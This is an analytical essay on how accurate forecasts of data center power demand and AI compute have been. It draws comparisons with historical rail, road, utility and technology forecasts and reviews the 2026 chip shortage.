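London Economics tried to test the utilities' forecasts without knowing which requests were real. A data center needs chips to use much power, so the utilities' forecasts can only come true if manufacturers make enough of them. The consulting firm did the calculation in four steps:

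1. It added up data center forecasts for regions with 77% of US generating capacity, using the low case where there was one. The total rose from just under 9 gigawatts in 2024 to 65 in 2030, an increase of about 57 gigawatts, or 9.5 a year.
2. It estimated how much power a data center needs for each AI chip, including cooling, storage and networking. The figure was a little over 1,500 watts in 2025, rising to 1,750 by 2030.
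3. It divided the growth in load by the power per chip. US data centers would need 5.8 million new AI chips a year.
4. It projected world production from 3.85 million chips in 2023 to 7.9 million in 2030, or 10.7% growth a year.

World chip production from 2025 to 2030 would then be enough for 63 gigawatts of data centers, and the US would need 90% of it for the utilities' forecasts to be right. Since the US accounts for less than half of world demand for chips, London Economics concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

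The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth is weak. London Economics took its growth rates from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, but AI chips are a small, fast-growing part of that industry. It also counted only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel and left out those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

The conclusion depends heavily on this step. If production grew 30% a year from London Economics' 2025 figure, manufacturers would make about 65 million chips by 2030 instead of 39 million, and US data centers would need 54% of them. That is still more than the country's current share, but not impossible. Newer chips also draw more power than the 2023 model the firm started from, so a gigawatt of data centers needs fewer of them.

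The Southern Environmental Law Center sponsored the study. It opposes many of the gas plants and pipelines that utilities justify with these forecasts. But London Economics made several choices that favored the utilities, such as using their low cases and leaving out regions without a published forecast. It erred by underestimating the chip industry, a mistake it might have made for any client.

Another supply limit, the pace of grid connections, gives a stronger reason to doubt the forecasts. The US has never connected more than 7.1 gigawatts of data center capacity to its grid in one year, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). The forecasts that London Economics added up would require connecting 9.5 gigawatts every year in only part of the country.

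### From 10 gigawatts of requests to expected load

Utilities now make several corrections before they turn requests into a forecast. Suppose developers have asked a utility for 10 gigawatts, all for data centers that would open in 2029. The utility first sorts the requests by how far each has progressed and multiplies each group by a completion rate, the chance that a project will actually open in its territory. These rates are invented for the example:

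| Stage | Requested (GW) | Completion rate | Expected to open (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Deposit paid, study under way | 3 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Early inquiry | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Total | 10 | | 3.3 |

The requests are three times what the utility expects to open, which is the low end of Burke's range of three to five. The completion rates already account for duplicate requests, because a project that goes to another utility counts as one that didn't open here. A planner who applied those rates and then also divided by three to five would correct for duplicates twice.

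Forecasters then apply a utilization factor, because data centers rarely use all the power they request. Bessasparis and colleagues report that the California utility PG&E found its data centers' peak load averaged about 67% of their rated capacity. At that rate, 3.3 gigawatts of capacity produce a peak load of 2.2 gigawatts.

Data centers also take several years to fill with equipment, so the utility applies a ramp schedule. If a third of the load arrives each year, the peak is 0.7 gigawatts in 2029, 1.5 in 2030 and 2.2 in 2031. To forecast energy, the utility also needs the average load. If the average is 80% of the peak, the data centers will eventually use about 15.5 TWh a year. The capacity originally requested would have used 88 TWh a year at full power.

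The completion rates are the least certain numbers, because utilities have only a few years of experience with projects of this size. If 30% of the early inquiries went ahead instead of 10%, the final peak would be 2.9 gigawatts instead of 2.2.

An average can also mislead when projects are few and large. Suppose the early inquiries are five campuses of 1 gigawatt each. The table gives an expected total of half a gigawatt, but the actual total has a 59% chance of being zero and a 41% chance of being at least 1 gigawatt. Georgia Power deals with this by simulating thousands of combinations of projects and using the median. But if AI companies cut their spending, many projects could fail together, so a simulation that treats their chances as independent will produce too narrow a range.

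AEP Ohio counts only projects with signed agreements, so it doesn't have to guess which early inquiries will become projects, but it may be unprepared for those that do. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, also forecasts much less demand than developers have planned. Crosier and colleagues report that developers have planned about 100 gigawatts of data centers in the state, while ERCOT's 2025 forecast had 33 gigawatts of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency by 2031.

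Deposits and minimum bills instead change what developers ask for. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centers in AEP Ohio's area to pay for 12 years for 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. Requests fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the missing 17 gigawatts may have been real projects that went to another state, but developers with no firm plans had the strongest reason to withdraw. Other contracts are much weaker. London Economics found minimum bills as low as 50% of the contracted power and terms as short as one year.

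A third of planned US data centers would generate their own power on site, according to a study cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. These data centers add compute but increase a utility's load less than those that rely on the grid, so forecasters of compute and forecasters of grid demand need to treat them differently.

### What actual load and the 2026 forecasts show

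While utilities were removing projects from their queues, national forecasters were raising their projections. Xie and colleagues plot three forecasts of US data center capacity through 2030 that the consulting firm McKinsey published in March, September and December 2024. Each is higher than the one before. A forecaster who makes full use of the available evidence should be about as likely to revise down as up, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is adjusting too slowly. Utilities did this on the way down in the 1970s. Two revisions by one firm prove little, but others have moved the same way:

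| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity in 2030 | Range of demand in 2030 is 60% higher |
| BloombergNEF | Little more than half the new figure | 194 gigawatts by the mid-2030s |
| Berkeley Lab | 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity in 2028 | 9.5% to 15.3% in 2030 |

The earlier EPRI range comes from WRI, an environmental research group, and the revision comes from *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) by EPRI, the electric industry's research institute. If total US electricity use stayed the same, a 60% increase would move the range to roughly 7% to 15%. Some values that EPRI once considered too high to include are now in the middle of its range.

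Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has become more certain about data centers' future share of US electricity use, but has hardly changed its view of the middle of the range. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) has a central estimate of 11.8% for 2030, up from 4.4% in 2023. The previous forecast was for 2028. Extending that forecast's growth rates to 2030 gives a range of about 8% to 18%, and the new range has a higher low end and a lower high end.

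Actual electricity use has started to rise. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, US electricity use has grown more than 4% since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, more than it grew in the previous 15 years. International Energy Agency figures in *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use* (2026) show growth of 2.8% in 2024 and 2% in 2025, with data centers responsible for about half of the 2025 increase.

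Half of a 2% increase is about 40 TWh, which means data centers' electricity use grew by more than 20% in one year, faster than its average since 2018. Their share of US electricity has to grow about 21% a year to reach Berkeley Lab's 11.8% in 2030, so growth in 2025 was roughly on course. This calculation is rough because "about half" could mean anything from 40% to 60%.

The same 40 TWh suggests that utilities forecast too much new load. It equals an average load of 4.6 gigawatts, or a peak of a little under 6 if data centers average 80% of their peak. London Economics added up utility forecasts covering only 77% of the country, and these implied more than 9 gigawatts of new load in 2025. The forecasts were apparently too high by at least a third for 2025, the year London Economics published its study, even though data centers were growing very fast.

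Growth in electricity demand is also uneven. Koomey (2026), in *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, showed that of four large utility areas in Ohio, only AEP Ohio's had seen significant growth in recent years. A national forecast can be right while most of the utilities that rely on it build too much and a few run short of capacity.

Customers can start paying for forecast demand before it exists. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have capacity available in a future year, and it uses a demand forecast to decide how much to buy. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers that developers expected to open in 2027 and 2028. By the July 2026 auction, PJM's forecast for the year starting in 2028 had risen by about 2 gigawatts, largely because of data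 centers, but the auction attracted only about half a gigawatt of new supply. The region could be short of power if the data centers open on time, and households will have paid higher prices to prepare for them even if they don't.

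## Do demand forecasts for infrastructure usually come out too high?

The utilities behind the NERC fan and the carriers behind the fiber glut greatly overestimated demand, but people remember those cases because they went so badly. To find out how forecasts usually turn out, researchers have compared forecasts with outcomes across large sets of projects. Forecasts for rail lines and toll roads tend to be much too high, while forecasts for free roads are often wrong but about as likely to be too low as too high.

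### Rail lines and roads

The best-known sample comes from *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005), which compares first-year traffic on 210 transport projects with the forecasts officials had when they decided to build. The projects were in 14 countries, cost about $59 billion in total, and opened between 1969 and 1998.

| | Rail | Road |
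|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 25 | 183 |
| Average traffic compared with forecast | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Share more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Share more than 20% above forecast | 0% | 28% |

The rail column leaves out two German lines that carried far more passengers than expected. Including them reduces the average shortfall to 39.5%. The forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain was 2.5 times actual traffic, so the operator has platforms too long for its trains and spare trains parked in the depot.

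Half of the road forecasts were more than 20% too high or too low. Ordinary uncertainty could produce errors like these, but it is very unlikely to explain why none of the 25 rail forecasts was more than 20% too low.

The sample can't be split into toll roads and free ones, but Robert Bain and his colleagues at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's studied toll roads. Across 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels, first-year traffic averaged 77% of the forecast, according to Australia's transport research bureau (BITRE 2019). A road that gets 77% of its forecast traffic had a forecast 30% too high. Part of the gap may close later, because drivers take time to find a new road.

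Bain also compared toll roads with the mostly free roads in Flyvbjerg's sample. The errors varied about as widely in both groups, but the toll-road forecasts tended to be too high, which he attributes to optimism (as described in World Bank 2022). Another possible reason is that toll-road forecasters must estimate how many people will pay to use a road, which is harder than estimating how many want to use a free one.

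Flyvbjerg and his coauthors found no sign that forecasts had improved over 30 years, even though traffic models had become far more sophisticated.

### Utility plans after 2000

*Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared long-term plans that 12 utilities in the western United States had published in the early and mid-2000s with actual demand up to 2014. Eleven of the 12 had overestimated growth in electricity use. On average they expected 1.6% a year, but use hardly grew. Of the 11 utilities that forecast peak demand, eight overestimated its growth too.

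The errors in total electricity use were smaller, since an error in the growth rate takes years to accumulate. Over the whole period, the typical utility forecast 6% or 7% more electricity than its customers used. The worst, Portland General Electric, forecast 19% more.

The recession that began in 2008 explains a good deal of this. It hit all 12 utilities at once, so they don't amount to 12 independent tests. But the utilities also overestimated growth in plans they wrote after the recession had started. These are the forecasts of Avista, a utility in the Pacific Northwest:

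| First year of forecast | Forecast growth to 2014 | Actual growth to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.35% a year | −0.07% a year |
| 2007 | 2.60% | −0.38% |
| 2009 | 1.78% | −0.41% |
| 2011 | 1.62% | −1.11% |

Avista lowered its forecasts, but demand weakened too, so the error in the growth rate was larger in the last row than in the first. In its 2009 plan, Avista expected the recession to end by 2011, and in its 2011 plan, it still expected it to end that year. It was 2015 before Avista reported that jobs and population were recovering.

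Eleven of the utilities published later forecasts, and the error in the growth rate shrank between the first forecast and the last at only four of them. This comparison makes updating look worse than it was, because errors in later forecasts had fewer years to compound. Portland General's error rose from about 1.6 percentage points a year to 2.5, but the first error compounded over seven years, adding about 11% to the forecast for 2014, and the second over only two, adding about 5%. These percentages exclude any error in the starting level.

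Carvallo and colleagues also mention that factories tell a utility when they plan to move in or expand, but rarely give notice that they are about to close. A utility that adds up what its customers tell it will therefore forecast too much demand, even with honest customers, a sound model and no recession.

### Optimism, deception and selection

Forecasters can overestimate demand in good faith. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools, and its members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the most experienced member recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on, finished after eight years, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used. Nobody gained from the low estimate. The members had taken what Kahneman calls the inside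 view, planning from the details of their own project and ignoring the record of others.

Promoters may also inflate forecasts on purpose. Flyvbjerg and colleagues believe this explains much of the error in rail, where cities compete harder for government money than they do for roads. They collected explanations for the errors at 234 projects from project managers and researchers. For rail, deliberately slanted forecasts were the second most common explanation. For roads, people mostly blamed technical problems, such as old traffic counts and towns that didn't grow as planned. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people may not give the real reasons for an error.

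A third explanation is selection, which doesn't require forecasters to be optimistic or dishonest. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) point out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that governments build the projects with the best forecasts, and these are disproportionately the projects whose forecasts happened to be too high.

Suppose a government is considering nine rail lines. Three would attract 80 passengers a day, three 100 and three 120 (in thousands). In each group one forecast is 30 too low, one is exactly right and one is 30 too high:

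| Actual passengers | Low forecast | Correct forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 80 | **110** |
| 100 | 70 | 100 | **130** |
| 120 | 90 | **120** | **150** |

Across all nine lines, forecast and actual passenger numbers both average 100, so the forecasts are unbiased. The government builds every line with a forecast of at least 110, which means the four in bold. Those four have an average forecast of 127.5 passengers but attract an average of 105, a shortfall of 18%. An auditor who sees only the finished lines will conclude that the forecasters exaggerated.

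If the government then requires a forecast of at least 125, it builds only the two lines with forecasts of 130 and 150. These attract 110 on average, against an average forecast of 140, so the shortfall grows to 21%. The stricter rule still helps, because it selects busier lines. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that both results hold in general, under mild assumptions.

They also tested how large the effect could be, using 461 road and rail projects that competed for places in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the official figures as true, added random errors and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. The estimated benefits of the chosen projects were about 15% too high with typical errors of 30%, and about 30% too high with errors of 50%.

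Selection can therefore account for an overestimate like that of the toll roads, where the company that wins a contract may well be the one with the most optimistic forecast. It explains the rail forecasts less well, which on average were double the actual traffic. Governments also choose among road projects, yet road traffic came in slightly above forecast. Selection explains little about the western utilities, because each one has to serve its territory regardless of the forecast. Eliasson and Fosgerau say that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that promoters may well exaggerate too.

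### Forecasts that were far too low

The most famous underestimate is of mobile phone use. Around 1980, as the story goes, AT&T asked the consulting firm McKinsey how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000, and McKinsey answered about 900,000. By the end of 2000, the United States alone had some 109 million subscribers, about 120 times as many. The sourcing is weak, though. *The Economist* told the story in 1999, almost two decades later, and retellings differ on whether the forecast was for the United States or the world. McKinsey's report does not seem to be public. AT&T did later have to buy the mobile operator McCaw to enter the business, paying more than $11 billion in 1994.

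Solar power forecasts are much better documented, because the International Energy Agency publishes its projections every year. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted them against actual installations. Year after year, the agency's main scenario projected that annual additions would stay roughly level, but they rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2023. The agency objects that its scenarios show the consequences of existing policies and are not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

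In both cases the product became much cheaper and better than the forecasters expected. According to *The Economist*, McKinsey's consultants had noted that the handsets were heavy, the batteries ran out and calls cost too much, which was all true at the time.

Forecasts can also come out too low when forecasters assume a recent slump will last. Danish road traffic fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and planners adjusted their models as if the change were permanent. When traffic boomed again in the 1980s, their average error rose from 3% to 55%. American utilities made the opposite mistake after the same crises by treating the slump as temporary.

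### Britain's railway mania

In the 1840s British investors built railways that proved very useful but lost them a lot of money. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new lines, four times what was already running, and companies had built about half of that by the early 1850s. The network reached 20,000 miles only around 1920, according to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Shareholders had hoped for dividends of 10% a year but got about 2.8% from 1849 to 1858, slightly less than safe government bonds had been paying.

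Railway companies hired "traffic takers", who counted the stagecoach passengers along a proposed route and assumed that a railway would carry twice as many. This crude method had a good record, so people had some reason to trust the forecasts in 1845. Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) cites a comparison of 1836 forecasts for six railways with their 1843 results. Revenue was 80% of the forecast, and Odlyzko estimates that by 1845 it was within 5% or 10% of it, though the lines had cost twice as much as planned. The railway boom of the 1830s was wildly speculative but made money for its investors (Odlyzko, *This time is different*, 2010).

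The method failed when many companies used it at the same time. Together, their forecasts implied that British railways would earn at least £24 million a year by about 1850, up from £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko checked this by applying the traffic takers' own rule to the whole country:

1. Tax records from 1834 imply that stagecoach passengers traveled about 358 million miles a year.
2. Doubling that gives 717 million passenger-miles by rail.
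3. At two pence a mile, the railways would earn about £6 million a year from passengers.

In 1845 freight brought in a little over half as much as passengers did. At that ratio, total revenue would be about £9.4 million, well under half of what the companies expected. Odlyzko thinks competition was probably the main reason for the gap, since several companies planned to carry the same passengers. Fiber carriers made the same mistake 150 years later, and utilities risk making it today when they count one data center project several times.

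By 1857 many railway lines were earning more than the traffic takers had forecast, but the demand had come several years late and the lines had cost more than planned. *The Economist* had written in 1855 that the railways were an honor to the country but "commercially, they are great failures." Some economic historians dispute that investors were deluded and argue that share prices followed dividends and growth throughout.

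### Correcting a forecast with a reference class

Kahneman's remedy for the inside view was to ask how similar projects had turned out. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors developed this into reference class forecasting, which has three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how far their results differed from their forecasts.
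3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its forecast.

Suppose a city forecasts 100,000 passengers a day on its first metro line. Rail lines in the sample attracted 51% fewer passengers than forecast on average, so the city should plan for about 49,000. It should also assume an 84% chance of fewer than 80,000, unless it has good reason to think its forecasters are better than everyone else's.

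Governments have mostly applied the method to costs. In 2004 Britain's Department for Transport introduced standard additions, called uplifts, based on Flyvbjerg's data. Rail planners had to add 40% to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

There is little evidence on whether such corrections improve demand forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite experiments in which people forecast more accurately after answering simple questions about similar cases. But when they wrote their paper, they had not come across any genuine reference class forecasts of travel demand, so they had none to test.

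In the example of the nine rail lines, if the government cuts every forecast by 18% and still builds four lines, it builds the same four, but it can budget properly because it now correctly expects 105 passengers on average. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that corrections can improve the choice of projects only if they differ between types of project, for example by cutting rail forecasts in half and leaving road forecasts alone. Even then, a promoter who knows that officials will halve his forecast can double it first. Where promoters exaggerate on purpose, Flyvbjerg and his coauthors therefore recommend having the forecasts independently reviewed and made public.

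### Which class fits AI compute?

The correction depends entirely on the class, and several classes are defensible for AI compute. The table shows what each would do to a forecast of 100 units:

| Reference class | Source | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rail lines | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 49 |
| Toll roads, bridges and tunnels | BITRE | 77 |
| Western US utilities, 2000s | Carvallo and colleagues | 94 |
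| Roads, mostly free | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 110 |

Each row is arguably comparable to AI compute. AI companies compete for investors' money as cities compete for rail funds. Data centers, like toll roads, need paying customers. Forecasting total compute is more like forecasting a utility's demand across its whole territory than forecasting traffic on one road. Free roads are the weakest match because drivers pay nothing when they use them, though many people also use AI without paying.

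None of these classes contains a new technology whose price was falling fast. Railways, fiber, mobile phones and solar panels look more like AI in that respect, but people remember them because the forecasts were so wrong. Applying the mobile-phone error would turn a forecast of 100 units into 12,000. A planner can't derive a distribution from four or five such cases, whose forecasts missed by large factors in both directions. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors acknowledge that the method is harder to use when a technology is unfamiliar.

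The companies that order the most chips will tend to be the ones with the highest forecasts of AI demand. By Eliasson and Fosgerau's reasoning, the forecasts behind actual construction are therefore probably too high on average, even if the forecasts of all analysts and executives taken together are unbiased. A forecast by an independent analyst who builds nothing doesn't need to be lowered for this reason.

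A correction based on roads and railways may also be too small for AI compute. Traffic usually grows by a few percent a year, so an error in its forecast growth rate takes many years to produce a large miss. AI chip sales, measured in computing power, have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If a planner forecasts four more years of growth at that rate and sales instead grow 1.9-fold a year, they will reach a third of the forecast, a larger shortfall than the average rail line's.

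## How accurate have forecasts of AI compute been so far?

People have published forecasts of AI compute for less than ten years, so the record is much shorter than the one for railway or power plant forecasts. The first famous forecast was far too high, but most of those made since 2023 have been too low.

### The trend that broke in 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many arithmetic operations developers had used to train well-known models. From 2012, the number used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about tenfold a year. Chips had improved, but most of the growth came from researchers learning to run more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, and warned against being confident that it would stop soon.

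OpenAI judged that absolute limits were still far away, because the chips behind the largest runs cost a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. But if the largest run uses ten times more computing each year and a dollar buys a third more, spending on that run has to grow 7.5-fold a year, which takes it from $5 million to $1 trillion in about six years. Within two months, Carey (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and examined what would happen if it continued.

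The trend described in "AI and Compute" stopped almost at once. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a run 100 times larger than that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion. Growth later resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

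### Forecasting from power and factories

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, examines whether developers could keep making training runs four times larger every year. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 5,000 times as many as Meta's Llama 3.1. Epoch AI checked whether there would be enough electricity:

1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts.
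2. By 2030, chips would do four times as much work per watt, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24.
3. A run 5,000 times larger would therefore need about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts.
4. US data centers could grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 at 15% a year, in line with several forecasts by utilities and analysts. Other computing would take 60, which leaves 30 for AI.
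5. The company with the most capacity might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run, or 8 gigawatts.

Since 8 gigawatts is more than 6, the run looked feasible. Epoch AI made similar checks for chips, training data and communication delays. It did not assess whether anyone would choose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars this way. The analysis therefore estimates how far developers could scale, and slower growth would not prove it wrong.

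Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted how much compute the world would actually have. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about three years, but Dean based the part on chip production on public information about suppliers. He multiplied two growth rates:

growth in computing power sold = growth in chip area produced × growth in performance per unit of area.

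For performance, he continued a past trend of 1.35-fold growth a year. He checked it against Nvidia's plans, which pointed to a chip with six times the H100's performance on 2.4 times the area by about 2027. That is a 2.5-fold gain in performance per unit of area over three years, which matches the trend.

Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production. He ruled out silicon wafers because AI chips had used at most 3% of the output of the most advanced lines at TSMC, which makes most of them. Suppliers of packaging and memory expected to grow about 1.6-fold a year, but they had just expanded 2.5-fold in one year. Dean assumed they would beat their plans and double output annually, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. That gave annual growth of about 1.65-fold in chip production and 2.25-fold in the world's total compute.

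Dean's forecast was close. He predicted 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number sold by then at about 20 million, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Dean also predicted 40 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI found that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that pace the total would be about 50 million. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, similarly found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that compute was "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. However, overall AI progress on the measures it had quantified was only about 65% as fast as predicted.

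Dean's forecast of compute was accurate, but his forecast of electricity use was much worse. He expected the world's AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, but in January 2026 Epoch AI compared their power capacity to New York State's peak use, which is roughly 30 gigawatts. He had assumed that each H100-equivalent made in 2025 would need 750 watts, about half of what Amazon's New Carlisle site uses per H100-equivalent.

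Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of power was also low. The organization projected that American AI capacity would grow 47% a year from 3 gigawatts in 2023, which implies 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. If at least half of the world's 30 gigawatts was in the US, the actual figure was more than twice that, though the two counts may not cover the same facilities. Epoch AI had called its estimate conservative because it assumed power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast.

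Its range for chip production, growth of 30% to 100% a year, has held so far. Total computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, and dividing that by Dean's factor of 1.35 implies that production grew about 85% a year. TSMC had expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year in dollars, which Epoch AI converted to about 35% more chips a year.

### Forecasting from spending

AMD, which competes with Nvidia in selling AI chips, regularly estimates how much customers will spend on them. In June 2023 it expected a market of $150 billion in 2027. Six months later it raised that to $400 billion, or about 70% growth a year, and it has since forecast $500 billion for 2028. Nvidia's revenue alone was $215.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, most of it from data centers. That was more than AMD had first expected the whole market to be worth in 2027. Even the $400 billion forecast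 implied a market of only about $134 billion in 2025. AMD underestimated the market even though it had a strong incentive to overstate it.

Wall Street analysts' forecasts have also been too low. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts predicted on average at the start of both 2024 and 2025 that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure would grow about 20% that year. It grew more than 50% both times. Late in 2025 they expected about $530 billion for 2026, but four of the companies now plan to spend $720 billion or more. Analysts base such forecasts largely on what the companies tell them, and the companies have kept raising their budgets during the year.

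A simple trend did better. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that these companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion. But this was an easy test because the quarter was already about half over. Adding a quarter's worth of 70% annual growth to the previous quarter's $140.6 billion gives $161 billion, which is only 3% too high.

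### Forecasts of a slowdown

In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published "AI's $600B Question". He doubled Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year because chips are only about half the cost of running a data center. He then doubled the result so that the companies renting the chips could earn a 50% margin. AI therefore had to bring in $600 billion a year from customers. Cahn put actual AI revenue at $100 billion, a generous estimate, which left a gap of $500 billion.

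Comparing one year's hardware spending with one year's revenue exaggerates the gap, but the formula is still useful for tracking the gap over time. Applied to Nvidia's latest annual revenue, it implies that customers would have to pay about $860 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year at their current rate. Other companies earn AI revenue too, but the gap has probably grown in dollars.

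Cahn asked whether investors would get their money back, which is still unknown. He expected AI to create a great deal of value and didn't predict that companies would stop building. But he did expect competition to push down the price of renting chips, since one company's chips are much like another's. Rental prices fell over the following year or so, then rose in 2026.

On January 27, 2025, investors reacted to DeepSeek's cheap models by selling Nvidia's shares. The price fell 17% that day, which cut the company's value by almost $600 billion. Many investors seemed to expect that AI companies would need fewer chips, but the computing power of the world's AI chips tripled that year.

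This doesn't prove the investors wrong, because a 17% drop in a share price is compatible with fast growth in chip sales if they had hoped for even faster growth or higher margins.

A month later, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data centers, and suggested that it might have more capacity than it needed. In March they said Microsoft had abandoned projects totaling about 2 gigawatts. They also reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of that capacity, and that Microsoft had decided to leave part of OpenAI's growth to other suppliers. By that autumn Microsoft was telling investors it was short of capacity.

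### The forecasts compared

The table scores each forecast by what had happened by late 2026. The third column includes what the forecaster used as demand, if anything.

| Date | Forecaster | Method and treatment of demand | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI | Trend; assumed developers would keep paying | Largest run could grow tenfold a year for several more years | Less than one doubling in three years |
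| June 2023 | AMD | Demand-side; expected spending on chips | $150 billion market in 2027 | Nvidia alone passed it two years early |
| December 2023 | AMD | Demand-side; expected spending on chips | $400 billion market in 2027 | Sales in 2025 well ahead of that path |
| Starts of 2024 and 2025 | Wall Street analysts | Demand-side; cloud companies' budgets | Capital expenditure grows about 20% a year | Grew more than 50% in both years |
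| June 2024 | Cahn | Demand-side; revenue from final customers | Large revenue gap, falling rental prices | Gap still open; prices fell, then rose |
| August 2024 | Epoch AI | Supply-side; left demand out | Chip production grows 30% to 100% a year | About 85% a year |
| January 2025 | Investors, after DeepSeek | Demand-side; less computing per model | Fewer chips needed | Stock of compute tripled that year |
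| February 2025 | TD Cowen | Demand-side; one company's leases | Possible oversupply at Microsoft | Microsoft short of capacity by autumn |
| April 2025 | Dean | Supply-side; assumed AI companies would buy the output | 18 million H100-equivalents by end of 2025, 40 million by end of 2026 | About 20 million, then on course for about 50 million |
| February 2026 | Epoch AI | Trend; no estimate of demand | $155.1 billion of capital expenditure in one quarter | $156.1 billion |

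None of the demand-side forecasts estimated how much customers would buy at different prices. AMD and the analysts forecast spending, which depends on both price and quantity, so a shortage that raised chip prices would have made their forecasts look too low even if they had been right about the number of chips sold.

### The shortage of 2026

The best evidence of a shortage is the price of renting chips, which Epoch AI says rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Normally the rent on a given chip falls as it ages and better ones appear. FutureParty, a newsletter, reported in April that rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had nearly doubled. The two figures may cover different chips and contracts.

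Anthropic's deal with xAI suggests how much a buyer in a hurry would pay. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. If the whole sum were for the first site, the rent would be up to $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent, about twice the purchase price of an H100. The actual rent is lower because the sum also covers part of the second site, and it includes power and buildings as well as chips.

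The most capable models also became more expensive. Tunguz, a venture investor, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice the price of its Opus 5. He also noted that the price of Google's flagship had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. This is weaker evidence, because the newer models could do more and customers may have valued them more highly. OpenAI was cutting the prices of its cheaper models at the time.

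Companies also rationed compute, as Anthropic did with its peak-hour quotas. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, an article from the spring, reports that Amazon blamed "capacity constraints" for limiting its growth, and that OpenAI's finance chief said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power. In *Is the AI compute crunch here*, the blogger Alderson pointed out that Anthropic's service was down for almost eight hours over 30 days, an availability of 98.92%, though outages can have other causes. In July, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, but he was also explaining a very large budget to shareholders.

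New capacity kept growing about 2.5-fold a year even though buyers were queuing for chips, because factories could add production lines only so fast. A forecast of faster growth based on those queues would have been wrong.

### Projections for 2027 and 2028

Morgan Stanley expects the shortage of data center capacity to get worse. In figures that MacCarthy quotes, the bank forecasts world demand of about 56 gigawatts in 2027, against 51 gigawatts of new facilities, and demand of 86 gigawatts in 2028, against a supply of 68. The shortfall would grow from 9% of demand to 21%.

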